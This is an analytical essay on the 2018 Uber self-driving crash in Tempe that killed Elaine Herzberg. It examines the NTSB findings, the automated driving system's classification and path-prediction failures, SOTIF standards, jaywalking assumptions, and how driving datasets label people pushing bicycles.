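# The 2018 Uber self-driving fatality in Tempe as a case of unstated requirements

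## The crash and what makes a requirement unstated

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle (SUV) that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system (ADS) was driving the car, using hardware and software to steer, brake and accelerate without a human. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when needed. Herzberg's death was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car.

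The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States, spent twenty months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account of the crash and gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while her phone distracted her. But much of the report describes a car in working order. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, and the ADS kept tracking her until the car hit her, but it never braked hard.

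A human driver who notices somebody halfway across the road slows down without needing a written instruction, but a machine needs that behaviour expressed in a form engineers can build and test. Here, a requirement is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough to check. An unstated requirement is a behaviour that people rely on but that no specification, test or labelled data set adequately expresses. Several such behaviours were central to the Tempe crash, which is unusually well documented, at least from the outside.

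### The car, the road and the test programme

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (hereafter "Uber"), which developed the ADS, had removed the third row of seats to make room for computers and had added its own sensors. A single lidar on the roof used laser pulses to measure distances in all directions, out to more than 100 metres. Eight radars reached up to 180 metres. The car also had eleven cameras, or ten according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the investigators' technical account of the ADS. Uber had last calibrated the sensors five days before the crash. Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever the ADS was on.

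North Mill Avenue had two northbound through lanes and a 45 mph limit near the crash site. Two left-turn lanes opened before the junction with Curry Road, so the northbound side was 51 feet wide where Herzberg crossed. She came from the car's left, off a landscaped median with decorative brickwork that looked like a footpath. The median had signs against crossing there, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. The road was dry and street lamps lit it.

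Tempe was one of five places where Uber tested, with 40 cars and 254 operators. The automated driving system would engage only on routes Uber had already mapped by driving them with the sensors running. The route that night was an 11.2-mile loop, which the fleet had driven about 50,000 times and this operator 73 times in automated mode. Uber capped the speed at 45 mph and ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow, but not darkness. Engineers call such a set of conditions an operational design domain, and a pedestrian crossing a city road at night fell within this one.

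The NTSB obtained Uber's list of 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. Uber's car was the striking vehicle in only two. In one, it hit a bent bollard that leaned into its lane. In the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming car and hit a parked one. In the remaining two incidents, a passer-by vandalised a stationary car. The list includes no collision with a pedestrian, but this is limited evidence that the system handled pedestrians safely, because an operator who brakes in time leaves no crash to list.

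### From detection to braking

The ADS handled everything around it in a fixed order, and most of the story lies in what each stage passed to the next.

Lidar, radar and cameras each detected objects, and the ADS merged their data using a priority scheme that favoured certain sensors and more recent observations. It then tracked each object by calculating its heading and speed and storing its past positions, known as its track history.

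Next the ADS classified the object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" (unidentified). It used the class to assign the object a goal, meaning an assumed destination or course. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. The ADS then generated several possible paths from the goal and the track history, and revised them with each new position.

The ADS assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other". It treated each one as stationary at its latest position and considered it an obstacle only if that position was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, though the ADS could predict their path across the road from their measured speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the ADS stopped using that object's tracking history.

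In the last stage, planning, the ADS started from the mapped route and adjusted speed and steering, usually slightly, when a predicted path crossed its own. If avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity), or changing the braking more abruptly than 5 metres per second cubed, the ADS treated the situation as an emergency. It then waited one second before responding to the hazard, a pause that Uber called action suppression.

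The planner therefore worked with a predicted path, never with Herzberg's actual movement across the road. That path depended on the goal the software assigned her, which in turn depended on how it classified her, so a classification error also affected the prediction and the planning.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The table below follows the timeline the NTSB compiled from the ADS data. The operator's actions come from the car's inward-facing camera and, for the last two rows, from the driving data.

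| Time to impact | Speed (mph) | Object class | Predicted path | System action | Operator action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Radar detects an object and estimates its speed | Looking down at the centre console, since about 6 s |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | Treats it as a new object with no track history | Looking down |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | New class, no track history | Looking down |
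| 3.9 s | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the SUV | No response; no conflict predicted | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and left through lane | At 3.6 s, plans to slow for a right turn ahead | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | New class, no track history | Looking down |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | No response; no conflict predicted | Looking down |
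| 1.5 s | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer round the object on its right | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its way | Steering plan no longer possible; emergency; action suppression begins | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its way | Suppression ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
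| 0.02 s | 39.0 | – | – | ADS disengages | Takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after impact | 37 | – | – | – | Brakes |

The ADS did not predict in any row that Herzberg would cross the road. From 5.2 to 1.2 seconds before the impact, it predicted either that she was standing still or that she was travelling north in the next lane, and in either case the car could have driven past her. It finally registered a conflict because of her position. Even at 1.2 seconds, when it correctly predicted the collision, it assigned her the path of a bicycle in the SUV's lane, based on a bicycle's usual goal.

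The car first responded to Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, when it planned to pass her on the right. That would have been a sensible way around a stationary object on the left edge of the lane, but she was walking from left to right, so the planned path led where she was heading. The car kept this plan for 0.3 seconds.

The drop in the speed column from nearly 45 mph to 39 before the car hit her was for the turn onto Curry Road, not braking for a pedestrian. The ADS planned a slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, but because of a short communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether it had begun when the operator took the wheel.

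The preliminary findings of 2018 give different figures. As summarised in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, an entry in an online research database, they put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact, at 43 mph, and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds before impact. They also include Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control. In the final account, however, the ADS could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared after the one-second pause if that would prevent a collision. Where the two accounts disagree, the later figures are based on a fuller analysis of the data.

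### Nothing broke

Investigators found no defect in the car's brakes, lights, suspension, tyres or electrical system that could have affected how it performed. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, but this is weak evidence on its own because a system can report only the faults its designers built checks for. Better evidence comes from a test after the crash, in which Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018. According to Uber, the newer version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. If so, the sensors had supplied enough data, and the problem was how the original software processed it. Uber ran this test itself, already knowing what had happened, so the result deserves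 some caution. The crash timeline supports the result, however, because radar and lidar had both detected her by 5.2 seconds before impact.

The system largely did what Uber had built it to do. Uber had designed it to drop an object's track history when the object's class changed, to treat unknown objects as stationary, and to wait a second in an emergency. The exception was classification. The software switched between the classes "vehicle" and "other" and never chose "pedestrian", because it was not good enough at recognising what was in front of it.

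Engineers use separate terms for these cases. The older standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers malfunctions, in which an electrical or electronic system departs from its intended function. For example, a sensor may fail, or a programming error may release the brakes when the specification requires them to hold. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is itself safe. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers cases in which the intended function is unsafe or the technology cannot perform it adequately. This subject is called "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

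ISO (2022) defines two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when activated by particular circumstances, called triggering conditions. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that does the same. A specification or technical limit also qualifies if it leaves the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse by the person in charge, such as a driver who falls asleep when he should be supervising.

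A cruise control's specification is insufficient if nobody has fully specified the following distance and the car ends up too close to the one in front. A sensor whose range is too short has a performance insufficiency. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which proposes a way of modelling such errors in AI-based driving systems, contrasts a braking level that someone specified too low for the situation with an object detector that misses too many obstacles. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls the two categories incomplete requirements and technical limitations, and notes that ISO 26262 generally leaves both out.

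A limit of this kind can exist even when every component works. The ADS's forward camera was working, but Herzberg becomes visible in its recording only about two seconds before the impact, and in the timeline every classification after the first comes from the lidar. The crash happened at night, when a working camera may still show too little.

None of this vocabulary had been published in a standard by March 2018. The first published version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), appeared ten months after the crash. It was a Publicly Available Specification, a preliminary kind of document, meant mainly for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of the industry's scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The first edition of the full standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), extended the scope to levels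 1 to 5, and ISO has since marked it for revision. Even that edition applies to systems in series production vehicles, so it would not cover a developmental ADS on a test car. The terms are useful for describing what went wrong at Tempe, but they can't be used to show that Uber broke a rule.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that the standard's definitions are circular: they explain hazardous behaviour in terms of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and define both of those in terms of hazardous behaviour. This is a serious problem for quantifying risk, but it matters less for sorting causes after a crash, since nobody doubts that driving into a pedestrian is hazardous. Because insufficiencies are defined in terms of hazardous behaviour, a gap in a specification counts as one only if it contributes to a hazard, and people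 often learn that it does because somebody gets hurt. ISO therefore calls the gap a "potential" insufficiency until the link is established.

*Risk Management Core* (2023) criticises ISO 21448 on more practical grounds. It argues that the standard gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for dealing with insufficiencies of specification, which can arise because developers do not know how the vehicle will need to behave on the road. The standard does aim to address the problem, with a clause on identifying functional insufficiencies, but developers can measure a sensor's range more easily than they can list what they have failed to think of.

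In ISO's terms, the ADS's lack of a crossing goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk looks like an insufficiency of specification, and its failure to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian looks like a performance insufficiency. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the traffic lanes, at night, between junctions. Neither insufficiency was obviously enough to cause the crash by itself. If the ADS had classified Herzberg correctly and consistently, it might have projected her path from her speed, even without a crossing goal. If a crossing goal had been available for pedestrians but she had still been misclassified, the ADS would never have assigned it to her. ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency, in which the shortcoming of one element does harm only in conjunction with the shortcomings of others. The NTSB likewise attributes the ADS's failure to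 predict her path to the wrong class, the unused track history and the missing goal together, and does not rank them.

### Four ways a need can go unmet

ISO's terms separate gaps in the specification from limits of the technology, but they do not cover how a gap arose. The remedy depends on how it arose, so it is useful to distinguish four situations.

- Nobody considered the need. Engineers specify headlights that dip automatically when they detect the lamps of an oncoming car. It occurs to no one that a person may be walking towards the car on an unlit lane. The walker carries no lamp, and gets the full beam in the face.
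- People assumed that something else would meet the need. A driver pulls out of a side road because her passenger has told her it is clear on the left. The passenger was looking for cars, and a cyclist is coming. The driver thought the passenger had covered it, and the passenger thought a quick glance was all she wanted.
- There was a stated aim but no stated limit. An instructor tells a learner to keep a safe distance. The learner stays two car lengths behind a lorry at 60 mph and believes he has done as he was told, and nothing in the instruction proves him wrong.
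- There was a stated requirement, and somebody or something did not meet it. The sign says 30 and the driver is doing 40.

Only the speeding driver broke a requirement that anyone could check. He is included for contrast, because after an accident it is easy to describe the other situations as if they also broke a stated requirement. Saying that the car "failed to detect a pedestrian" implies that a requirement specified how reliably, at what distance and in what light it should detect one. There may have been such a requirement. If so, the fix is better engineering or stricter enforcement. If there was only an aim, someone has to choose a number. If people assumed that another safeguard would cover the risk, someone has to check whether that safeguard works. If nobody considered the need at all, people need a way to look for such gaps.

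The boundaries are not sharp, and hindsight blurs them further. The classification failure could belong to any of four categories. If Uber had an internal target for recognising pedestrians in the dark, with a distance and a success rate, and the software fell short of it, the requirement was stated but not met. If the target was just to recognise pedestrians, it was an aim without a limit. If the engineers knew that the classifier would miss some people and counted on the operator to deal with them, they assumed that something else would meet the need. If it had never occurred to anyone that a person might be pushing something large, the requirement had not been considered at all. All four cases would produce the same 5.6 seconds of data, so only specifications, test reports, minutes and emails could distinguish them.

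### What the public record leaves out

Hardly any of those documents are public. The record contains no source code for the ADS, no training data, none of the results Uber used to judge its software ready for the road, and little about how Uber made most of its design decisions. Uber explained a few of them to investigators. For instance, it said it introduced action suppression because it was concerned about false alarms. But Uber gave these explanations after the fatal crash, and there are no documents in the record from the time of the decisions to compare them with.

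Investigators built their timeline table from data that Uber supplied. The company gave the NTSB a summary of the relevant data and, on request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data. Uber's chief of staff for the self-driving division and a senior Volvo adviser were both members of the investigating group on vehicle automation. That is no reason to suspect the figures, but some are better supported than others. Volvo's own control modules also recorded the car's motion around the time of the impact, and the investigators checked that the two sets of data agreed. They had no comparable second source for the object classes and predicted paths.

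Later scholarship does not add an independent account. *What's my role?* (2024), an academic study that uses the Tempe crash to model who was responsible for what, took most of its information from the NTSB's accident report and Uber's own report on its improved safety processes. When such studies agree with the NTSB, they are mostly repeating its findings. A civil trial might have made internal documents public, but Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court, and in 2019 prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable.

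The gap matters most for training data, the labelled examples from which a machine-learning system learns to recognise things. Nobody outside Uber can count the examples or read the instructions that the labellers followed, so every claim about what the data contained is an inference from how the system behaved. A popular explanation of the crash is that the data included too few people walking with bicycles. This may well be true. It would fit both the sequence of classes in the timeline and the newer software's better result, though that version also contained other changes.

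The NTSB's report explains the failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian in two inconsistent ways. In one passage, the NTSB writes that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalkers. Read literally, this means that where she was walking affected how the system classified her. Elsewhere, the NTSB writes that the system could classify people away from crosswalks as pedestrians but did not assign them a goal, and it attributes the misclassification to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The second account fits better with the description of how the software worked. Only the code could settle the question, and until someone publishes it, it remains uncertain whether the missing crosswalk impaired the system's ability to recognize Herzberg or only its ability to predict where she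 would go.

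## Pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk

Sensors cannot measure where a person intends to go, so Uber's ADS assigned goals to some pedestrians. A pedestrian near a crosswalk was given a goal, presumably to use the crosswalk. For pedestrians anywhere else, the ADS could rely only on their measured speed.

The NTSB writes that the ADS "might" predict a mid-block crossing from a pedestrian's speed, but does not say how long this took or how fast the person had to be moving. The prediction required more than one observation, because the ADS could not determine Herzberg's velocity when the lidar first detected her.

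The lack of a goal mattered most after the ADS reclassified an object, because it then dropped the object's track history. The ADS could still predict a path for an object reclassified as a bicycle by using its goal, but a newly reclassified pedestrian away from a crosswalk had neither a history nor a goal, so the ADS had no basis for predicting that she would move.

### Two rules for one road

Uber has not published the rule its engineers wrote, if they ever wrote one down. Worked back from the NTSB's description, it comes to something like this:

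> If a pedestrian is near a crosswalk, allow for the possibility that she will cross. If she is elsewhere, do not assume she is going anywhere. Once you have recognised her as a pedestrian for long enough to measure her speed, use that speed to project where she will go, and respond if she will cross your path.

A careful driver follows a different rule:

> If somebody is on the road, assume she is trying to cross, and slow down until she has crossed or is clearly waiting for you. If somebody is standing at the edge, be ready for her to step into the road.

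A driver mainly needs to know whether the person is on the road. A crosswalk makes a crossing more likely, but a person in a traffic lane is no less likely to be crossing because there isn't one. The driver also doesn't need to identify what she sees before she eases off the accelerator.

The two rules led to opposite conclusions on North Mill Avenue from the moment the radar first detected Herzberg. She was about 10 feet out from the median kerb, where the left-turn lanes begin, and hardly anybody stands there except to cross. The nearest crosswalk was about 125 yards away, so the software would have assigned her no destination even if it had correctly recognised her as a pedestrian.

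The layout of the road made crossing there fairly predictable. The brickwork on the 71-foot-wide median formed an X that looked like a pair of paths. The two nearest signs against crossing stood on the median's edge and faced the northbound road, and the city did not add signs readable from the median until after the crash. In the other direction, the next crosswalk was 2,700 feet away. Herzberg's husband and daughter sued Tempe for $10 million in 2019, citing the brick path, according to Streetsblog SF (2020). The city has since replaced it with rocks that are hard to walk on. However, the bricks cannot explain her whole route, because no walkway led to them from the Curry Road crosswalk and the NTSB could not establish how she reached the median.

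Pedestrians were uncommon on this stretch of road but not rare. At the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists there in 24 hours in June 2018, though a nearby concert probably raised the numbers that day. About 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound side. The ten-year crash history listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries, so a developer who looked only at accident records would have found no sign of danger to pedestrians.

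The width of the road also affected how much the missing goal could matter. The lane widths and the position of the first detection imply that Herzberg was walking at a little over 5 feet per second. At that pace, a person leaving the median needs about six seconds to reach the right-hand lane, where the SUV was, which is ample time to measure their speed. Someone stepping off the opposite kerb has only a 4-foot bicycle lane to cross first, which takes less than a second. A system that must watch a person walk before it expects them to cross will therefore do reasonably well with someone coming from the median but badly with someone stepping off that kerb.

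### Did the car ignore jaywalkers?

Much of the press coverage in November 2019 oversimplified all this, saying that the car could not handle jaywalking (crossing where the law does not allow it). McCausland (2019), in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, quoted an NTSB document as stating that the ADS could classify an object as a pedestrian only if the object was near a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* repeated this as fact.

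The claim is probably wrong. It matches the less plausible of the NTSB's two explanations for the misclassification. If the ADS could never classify people away from a crosswalk as pedestrians, the speed-based prediction described in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* would also have been useless. Still, McCausland quoted a document from the same investigation.

The ADS tracked Herzberg until the car hit her and could predict, though slowly, that a pedestrian would cross mid-block, so "ignored" is the wrong word. It came closest to ignoring her by treating unidentified objects as stationary, and nothing in the record suggests that this depended on whether a crosswalk was near.

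### Whether the missing goal mattered that night

One argument made soon after the NTSB's findings is that the missing goal did not contribute to Herzberg's death. The ADS could still infer that a pedestrian was crossing once the pedestrian had been moving for a while. More importantly, it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so its rule for pedestrians never applied. This argument was part of a wider case that the safety of a road test depends on the human supervising it.

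The argument is right, as far as it goes, that a crossing goal for pedestrians would not on its own have changed anything that night. The NTSB lists the missing goal among the reasons the ADS failed to predict her path, but it doesn't explain how a goal reserved for pedestrians could have helped someone the ADS took for a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. The argument assumes, however, that the ADS's classification didn't depend on location. If the document McCausland quoted was accurate after all, the ADS failed to recognise her because there was no crosswalk, and the assumption about where people cross was a direct cause.

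Suppose it was independent, and suppose the ADS had recognised her. What then? The answer depends on how steadily it did so.

If the ADS had classified her as a pedestrian from the first lidar detection, 5.2 seconds before impact, and kept that classification, the missing goal would probably have mattered little. In the timeline, once a new classification held, the ADS took between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds to replace a stationary prediction with a moving one. Those predictions were for vehicles and bicycles, whose goals helped the ADS predict their paths, so predicting a pedestrian's path might have taken longer. By simple arithmetic, the car needed roughly 140 feet to stop from about 45 mph within the braking limits that the ADS treated as ordinary. It could therefore have started braking as late as about two seconds before impact and still have stopped short of her.

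A crossing goal could have made the difference if the ADS had classified her as a pedestrian only some of the time. For about a second, the ADS switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other". A somewhat better classifier might have switched between "pedestrian" and "other" instead. The ADS would have discarded her history with each switch and, without a goal for her, gone back to treating her as stationary, even when it correctly identified her as a pedestrian. A classifier still under development is more likely to be right intermittently, as in this example, than always.

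The rule could also be read to cover cyclists, who cross roads between junctions too, riding or on foot. The *Vehicle Automation Report* mentions that the ADS never correctly predicted Herzberg's goal "as a jaywalking pedestrian or a cyclist". The ADS predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, so when it classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.5 seconds before the impact, it still predicted no conflict. If the ADS had considered crossing as a possible path for bicycles, it might have found the conflict then, perhaps half a second before it was too late for ordinary braking to prevent the impact. Even braking that started later would have reduced the speed of the impact.

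By this argument, the rule about pedestrians played no direct part in the crash. But the assumption behind the rule, that anything in a traffic lane away from a crosswalk is not crossing the road, still shaped the ADS's predictions through the goals for vehicles and bicycles.

### Where the rule came from

Traffic law is an obvious possible source of the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. Arizona forbids pedestrians to cross between adjacent signalled intersections except in a marked crosswalk, and the NTSB found that Herzberg broke the state's statutes. Somebody could have inferred from the prohibition that pedestrians would not cross elsewhere. That would have misread the law, because Arizona also requires drivers to take due care to avoid colliding with "any pedestrian on any roadway", including those who should not be there. The inference would also have been a poor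 fit for Uber's other test sites. Uber had its headquarters for automated driving in Pittsburgh and ran the same system on all its Volvo XC90s. Pittsburgh City Paper pointed out that Pennsylvania requires pedestrians to keep to crosswalks and intersections only in business districts. Elsewhere they may cross where they like if they yield to cars.

Convenience seems at least as likely. Uber's maps already contained the road markings, so goals could be attached to lanes and crosswalks. A mid-block crossing has no markings. To allow for one, the ADS would have to consider at every point along every kerb that a pedestrian might step out, and most of those predictions would be false. Uber told investigators that it worried about false alarms when it designed the ADS's emergency response. It may have had the same worry here, but the company has not said so.

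The rule could also have come from observed behaviour. Most people walking beside a road at any given moment are not about to cross it, so a developer who watched enough of them might reasonably make "no crossing" the default. But most people already standing in the traffic lanes are crossing. As the NTSB describes it, the rule depends on distance from a crosswalk, with no separate provision for a pedestrian who has already left the kerb.

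Nothing in the public record settles which of these it was, or whether anyone made a deliberate choice at all.

The record shows that other people at Uber knew pedestrians jaywalk. Operators trained on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists jaywalkers among the hazards in their training, along with animals and drivers who break the rules. Operators, including the one in the crash, told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the ADS was driving. Presumably the car's speed-based predictions dealt with some of those encounters and the operators with others, but there are no figures for either.

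Uber's training course told operators to watch for jaywalkers, so the company had apparently considered the need but gave the job to the operator and left it out of the software's goals. The speed-based fallback may mean that the software engineers had thought about mid-block crossings and judged measured speed sufficient, or it may equally have been a general default for any pedestrian without a goal. The people who wrote the prediction software may never have seen the training instruction.

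### The correction

By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had changed the ADS so that it could assign a pedestrian detected outside a crosswalk a possible goal of crossing mid-block. The ADS also now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed. Sources describe the new goal differently. The operations report describes the software as including "jaywalking as a variable", and McCausland quotes a statement that Uber had added jaywalkers to the ADS's "recognized objects". The final report describes a new goal for an existing class, which is the most specific account and fits best with how the ADS worked. That account covers only pedestrians, and the NTSB does not mention a similar goal for bicycles.

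Uber's rerun of the crash data with newer software cannot show how much the new goal contributed, because Uber did not report testing its changes one at a time. The crash also may not have prompted the new goal. The *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that Uber had been planning some technical changes before March 2018 but does not identify them. If a mid-block crossing goal was among them, Uber already knew of the gap when it sent the car out that night.

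Such a goal will probably make a car brake for people who stay on the kerb. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies after its changes, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, and at low speed a car can wait longer to see what a pedestrian does. A finer approach is to estimate how likely each future position is, without committing to a single destination. *Discrete Residual Flow for Probabilistic Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2019), a paper from Uber's researchers, describes a neural network that does this. The network takes in a bird's-eye view of the road and the people and vehicles on it, aligned with a detailed map, and updates the probabilities step by step into the future. It outperformed several established methods on a large set of urban data. Such a model needs no separate goal for mid-block crossings, but the probability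 it assigns to them depends on how often people crossed that way in the training data.

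## How a person pushing a bicycle is labelled in driving data

Training data determine which objects a model counts as pedestrians, as well as how often it expects people to cross. In supervised learning, the usual way to build a classifier, human annotators mark each object in recorded images or lidar scans and give it a class. A learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters of a mathematical function until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a pedestrian. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, that data determine how a learned algorithm behaves, as instructions do for a classical one.

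The white paper lists three sources of error in a learned function: the chosen type of function may be too limited, the training examples are only a sample, and the algorithm may stop before it finds the best parameters. Together these account for the difference between the learned function and a target function that gives the right answer for every input. But here the annotators' instructions determine the right answer. If they put people pushing bicycles among the cyclists, a classifier that does the same makes no error by this measure. Uber's ADS based an object's goal on its class, so such an instruction would have led the car to predict that a person on foot would ride along the lane. A labelling choice is therefore in effect a requirement on how the car behaves, even when the person making it only wants to keep the labels tidy.

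Uber's labels and training data are not public. Other organisations' labelling rules and experiments can show how such a gap arises, but not that it arose this way in Tempe. The ADS classified Herzberg as a bicycle for part of the last three seconds before the crash, and nobody outside Uber can tell whether that was a mistake or what it had been trained to do. Its earlier classifications of her, as "vehicle" and "other", look like mistakes under any labelling rule.

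### Why "pedestrian" has no complete definition

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, assumes that developers completely specify what each piece of safety software must do and then check every design step against that specification. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue that nobody can completely specify "pedestrian", because rules only partly capture everyday human categories. For example, an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule misses a pedestrian in a wheelchair. It also depends on words such as "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define in terms of pixels as "pedestrian" is. Another rule, that every pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, covers all pedestrians but also fits other objects, such as litter bins.

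Developers therefore rely on examples, but Salay and Czarnecki deny that a training set can replace a specification. A specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has encountered, while a training set covers only a finite number and may not be representative. Dangerous situations are often rare, so they make up little of the data. A model can also learn incidental details of its examples, and road conditions can come to differ from those in the recordings. The training process does not verify the model either, since it fits the model to the same examples.

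To estimate how much of ISO 26262 still works without a specification, Salay and Czarnecki went through the methods it recommends for verifying and testing software and judged which ones a developer could still use. They computed a score for each of the standard's four risk levels:

S = Σ C(m) × R(m) / Σ R(m)

Here C(m) is 1 if method m is still usable and 0 if not. R(m) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that risk level and 2 if it highly recommends it. Averaged over the four levels, the score was 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing, so about half of the standard's methods are still usable, counting the highly recommended ones double.

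Those scores are for software whose inner workings engineers can understand, which is generally not true of a neural network. Salay and Czarnecki also scored the opposite case, in which a specification exists but nobody can interpret the software, and got 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. They give no score for software that has no specification and cannot be interpreted, which is the usual situation for a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Such software can hardly score higher than the lower of the two results for each activity, which is 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. All of these scores are based on how many methods the researchers judged applicable, not on how many faults each method finds.

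One way around the problem is to set a less demanding requirement. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can have one, and engineers can program it without machine learning. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so if the purpose is to avoid hitting people, the second requirement covers the first. In Tempe, the ADS did detect an obstacle, but this was not enough because it needed the obstacle's class to predict where the obstacle was going.

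Salay and Czarnecki suggest a rule that comes closer to what was needed. When a pedestrian detector has low confidence, the car could treat any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian and plan for unpredictable movement. Herzberg was under that height, but the rule would have helped only if the software had registered low confidence. If the rule applied to every object all the time, the car would hesitate at litter bins, and Salay and Czarnecki accept that this would be unrealistic.

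For anything that still cannot be defined, they want developers to write the strongest partial specification they can and a set of requirements for the data. A partial specification can include invariants, which are changes to the input that must leave the output the same. Their examples include moving a person to another part of the image and adding snow to the scene. An invariant for the Tempe case could be that giving a walking person a bicycle to push must not change her class. Engineers could test that with pairs of images, without first defining a pedestrian. The data requirements would include broad coverage, with more examples where a mistake would do more harm.

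### Instructions to annotators

Published labelling rules from several organisations largely agree that a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) reproduces the official pedestrian instructions from Waymo, a robotaxi company that releases some of its recordings for research. Under these instructions, annotators label people on foot, including anyone pushing a bicycle, as pedestrians and people riding bicycles as cyclists. The *Mixed Signals* data set (Luo, 2025) defines pedestrians as individuals travelling on foot and has a separate class for bicycles, so the same person would be a pedestrian there too.

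*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) expresses in formal logic that a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. It uses 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long, in which annotators had marked objects with 41 labels for the type of road user, its action and its location. It adds 243 rules that every combination of labels must obey. One rule is "If an agent pushes an object then it is a pedestrian", and the definition of pushing an object covers bicycles, trolleys, pushchairs and wheelchairs. Another rule forbids combining "cyclist" with "push object".

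They kept a rule only if all the existing labels obeyed it. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians do not always do so. The goals in Uber's automated driving system had a similar assumption built in.

Labelling rules differ on how to treat the bicycle. Waymo's annotators include small carried items, such as an umbrella or a handbag, in a pedestrian's box, but leave out a bicycle or shopping cart she is pushing. Waymo's camera images have boxes only for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so a bicycle without a rider gets none. A detector trained on these labels could classify the person correctly but underestimate how much of the road she takes up, because the front wheel is well ahead of her. When Waymo (2022) released labels that assign a class to each lidar return, it acknowledged that boxes alone can leave out important information. Waymo lists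 23 classes for these labels, with separate ones for "bicycle" and "bicyclist". The standards body ASAM describes another option, labelling both objects and recording the relation between them, and gives a pedestrian and a bicycle as its example.

Waymo also tells annotators not to label an object if they cannot tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. This prevents guesswork, but at night lidar can detect a person whom the camera barely shows. Annotators who followed this rule and judged each camera image on its own would have left Herzberg unlabelled for the roughly three seconds between the first lidar detection and her appearance in the forward camera's recording. A training set built this way will probably contain few lidar examples of distant people in the dark.

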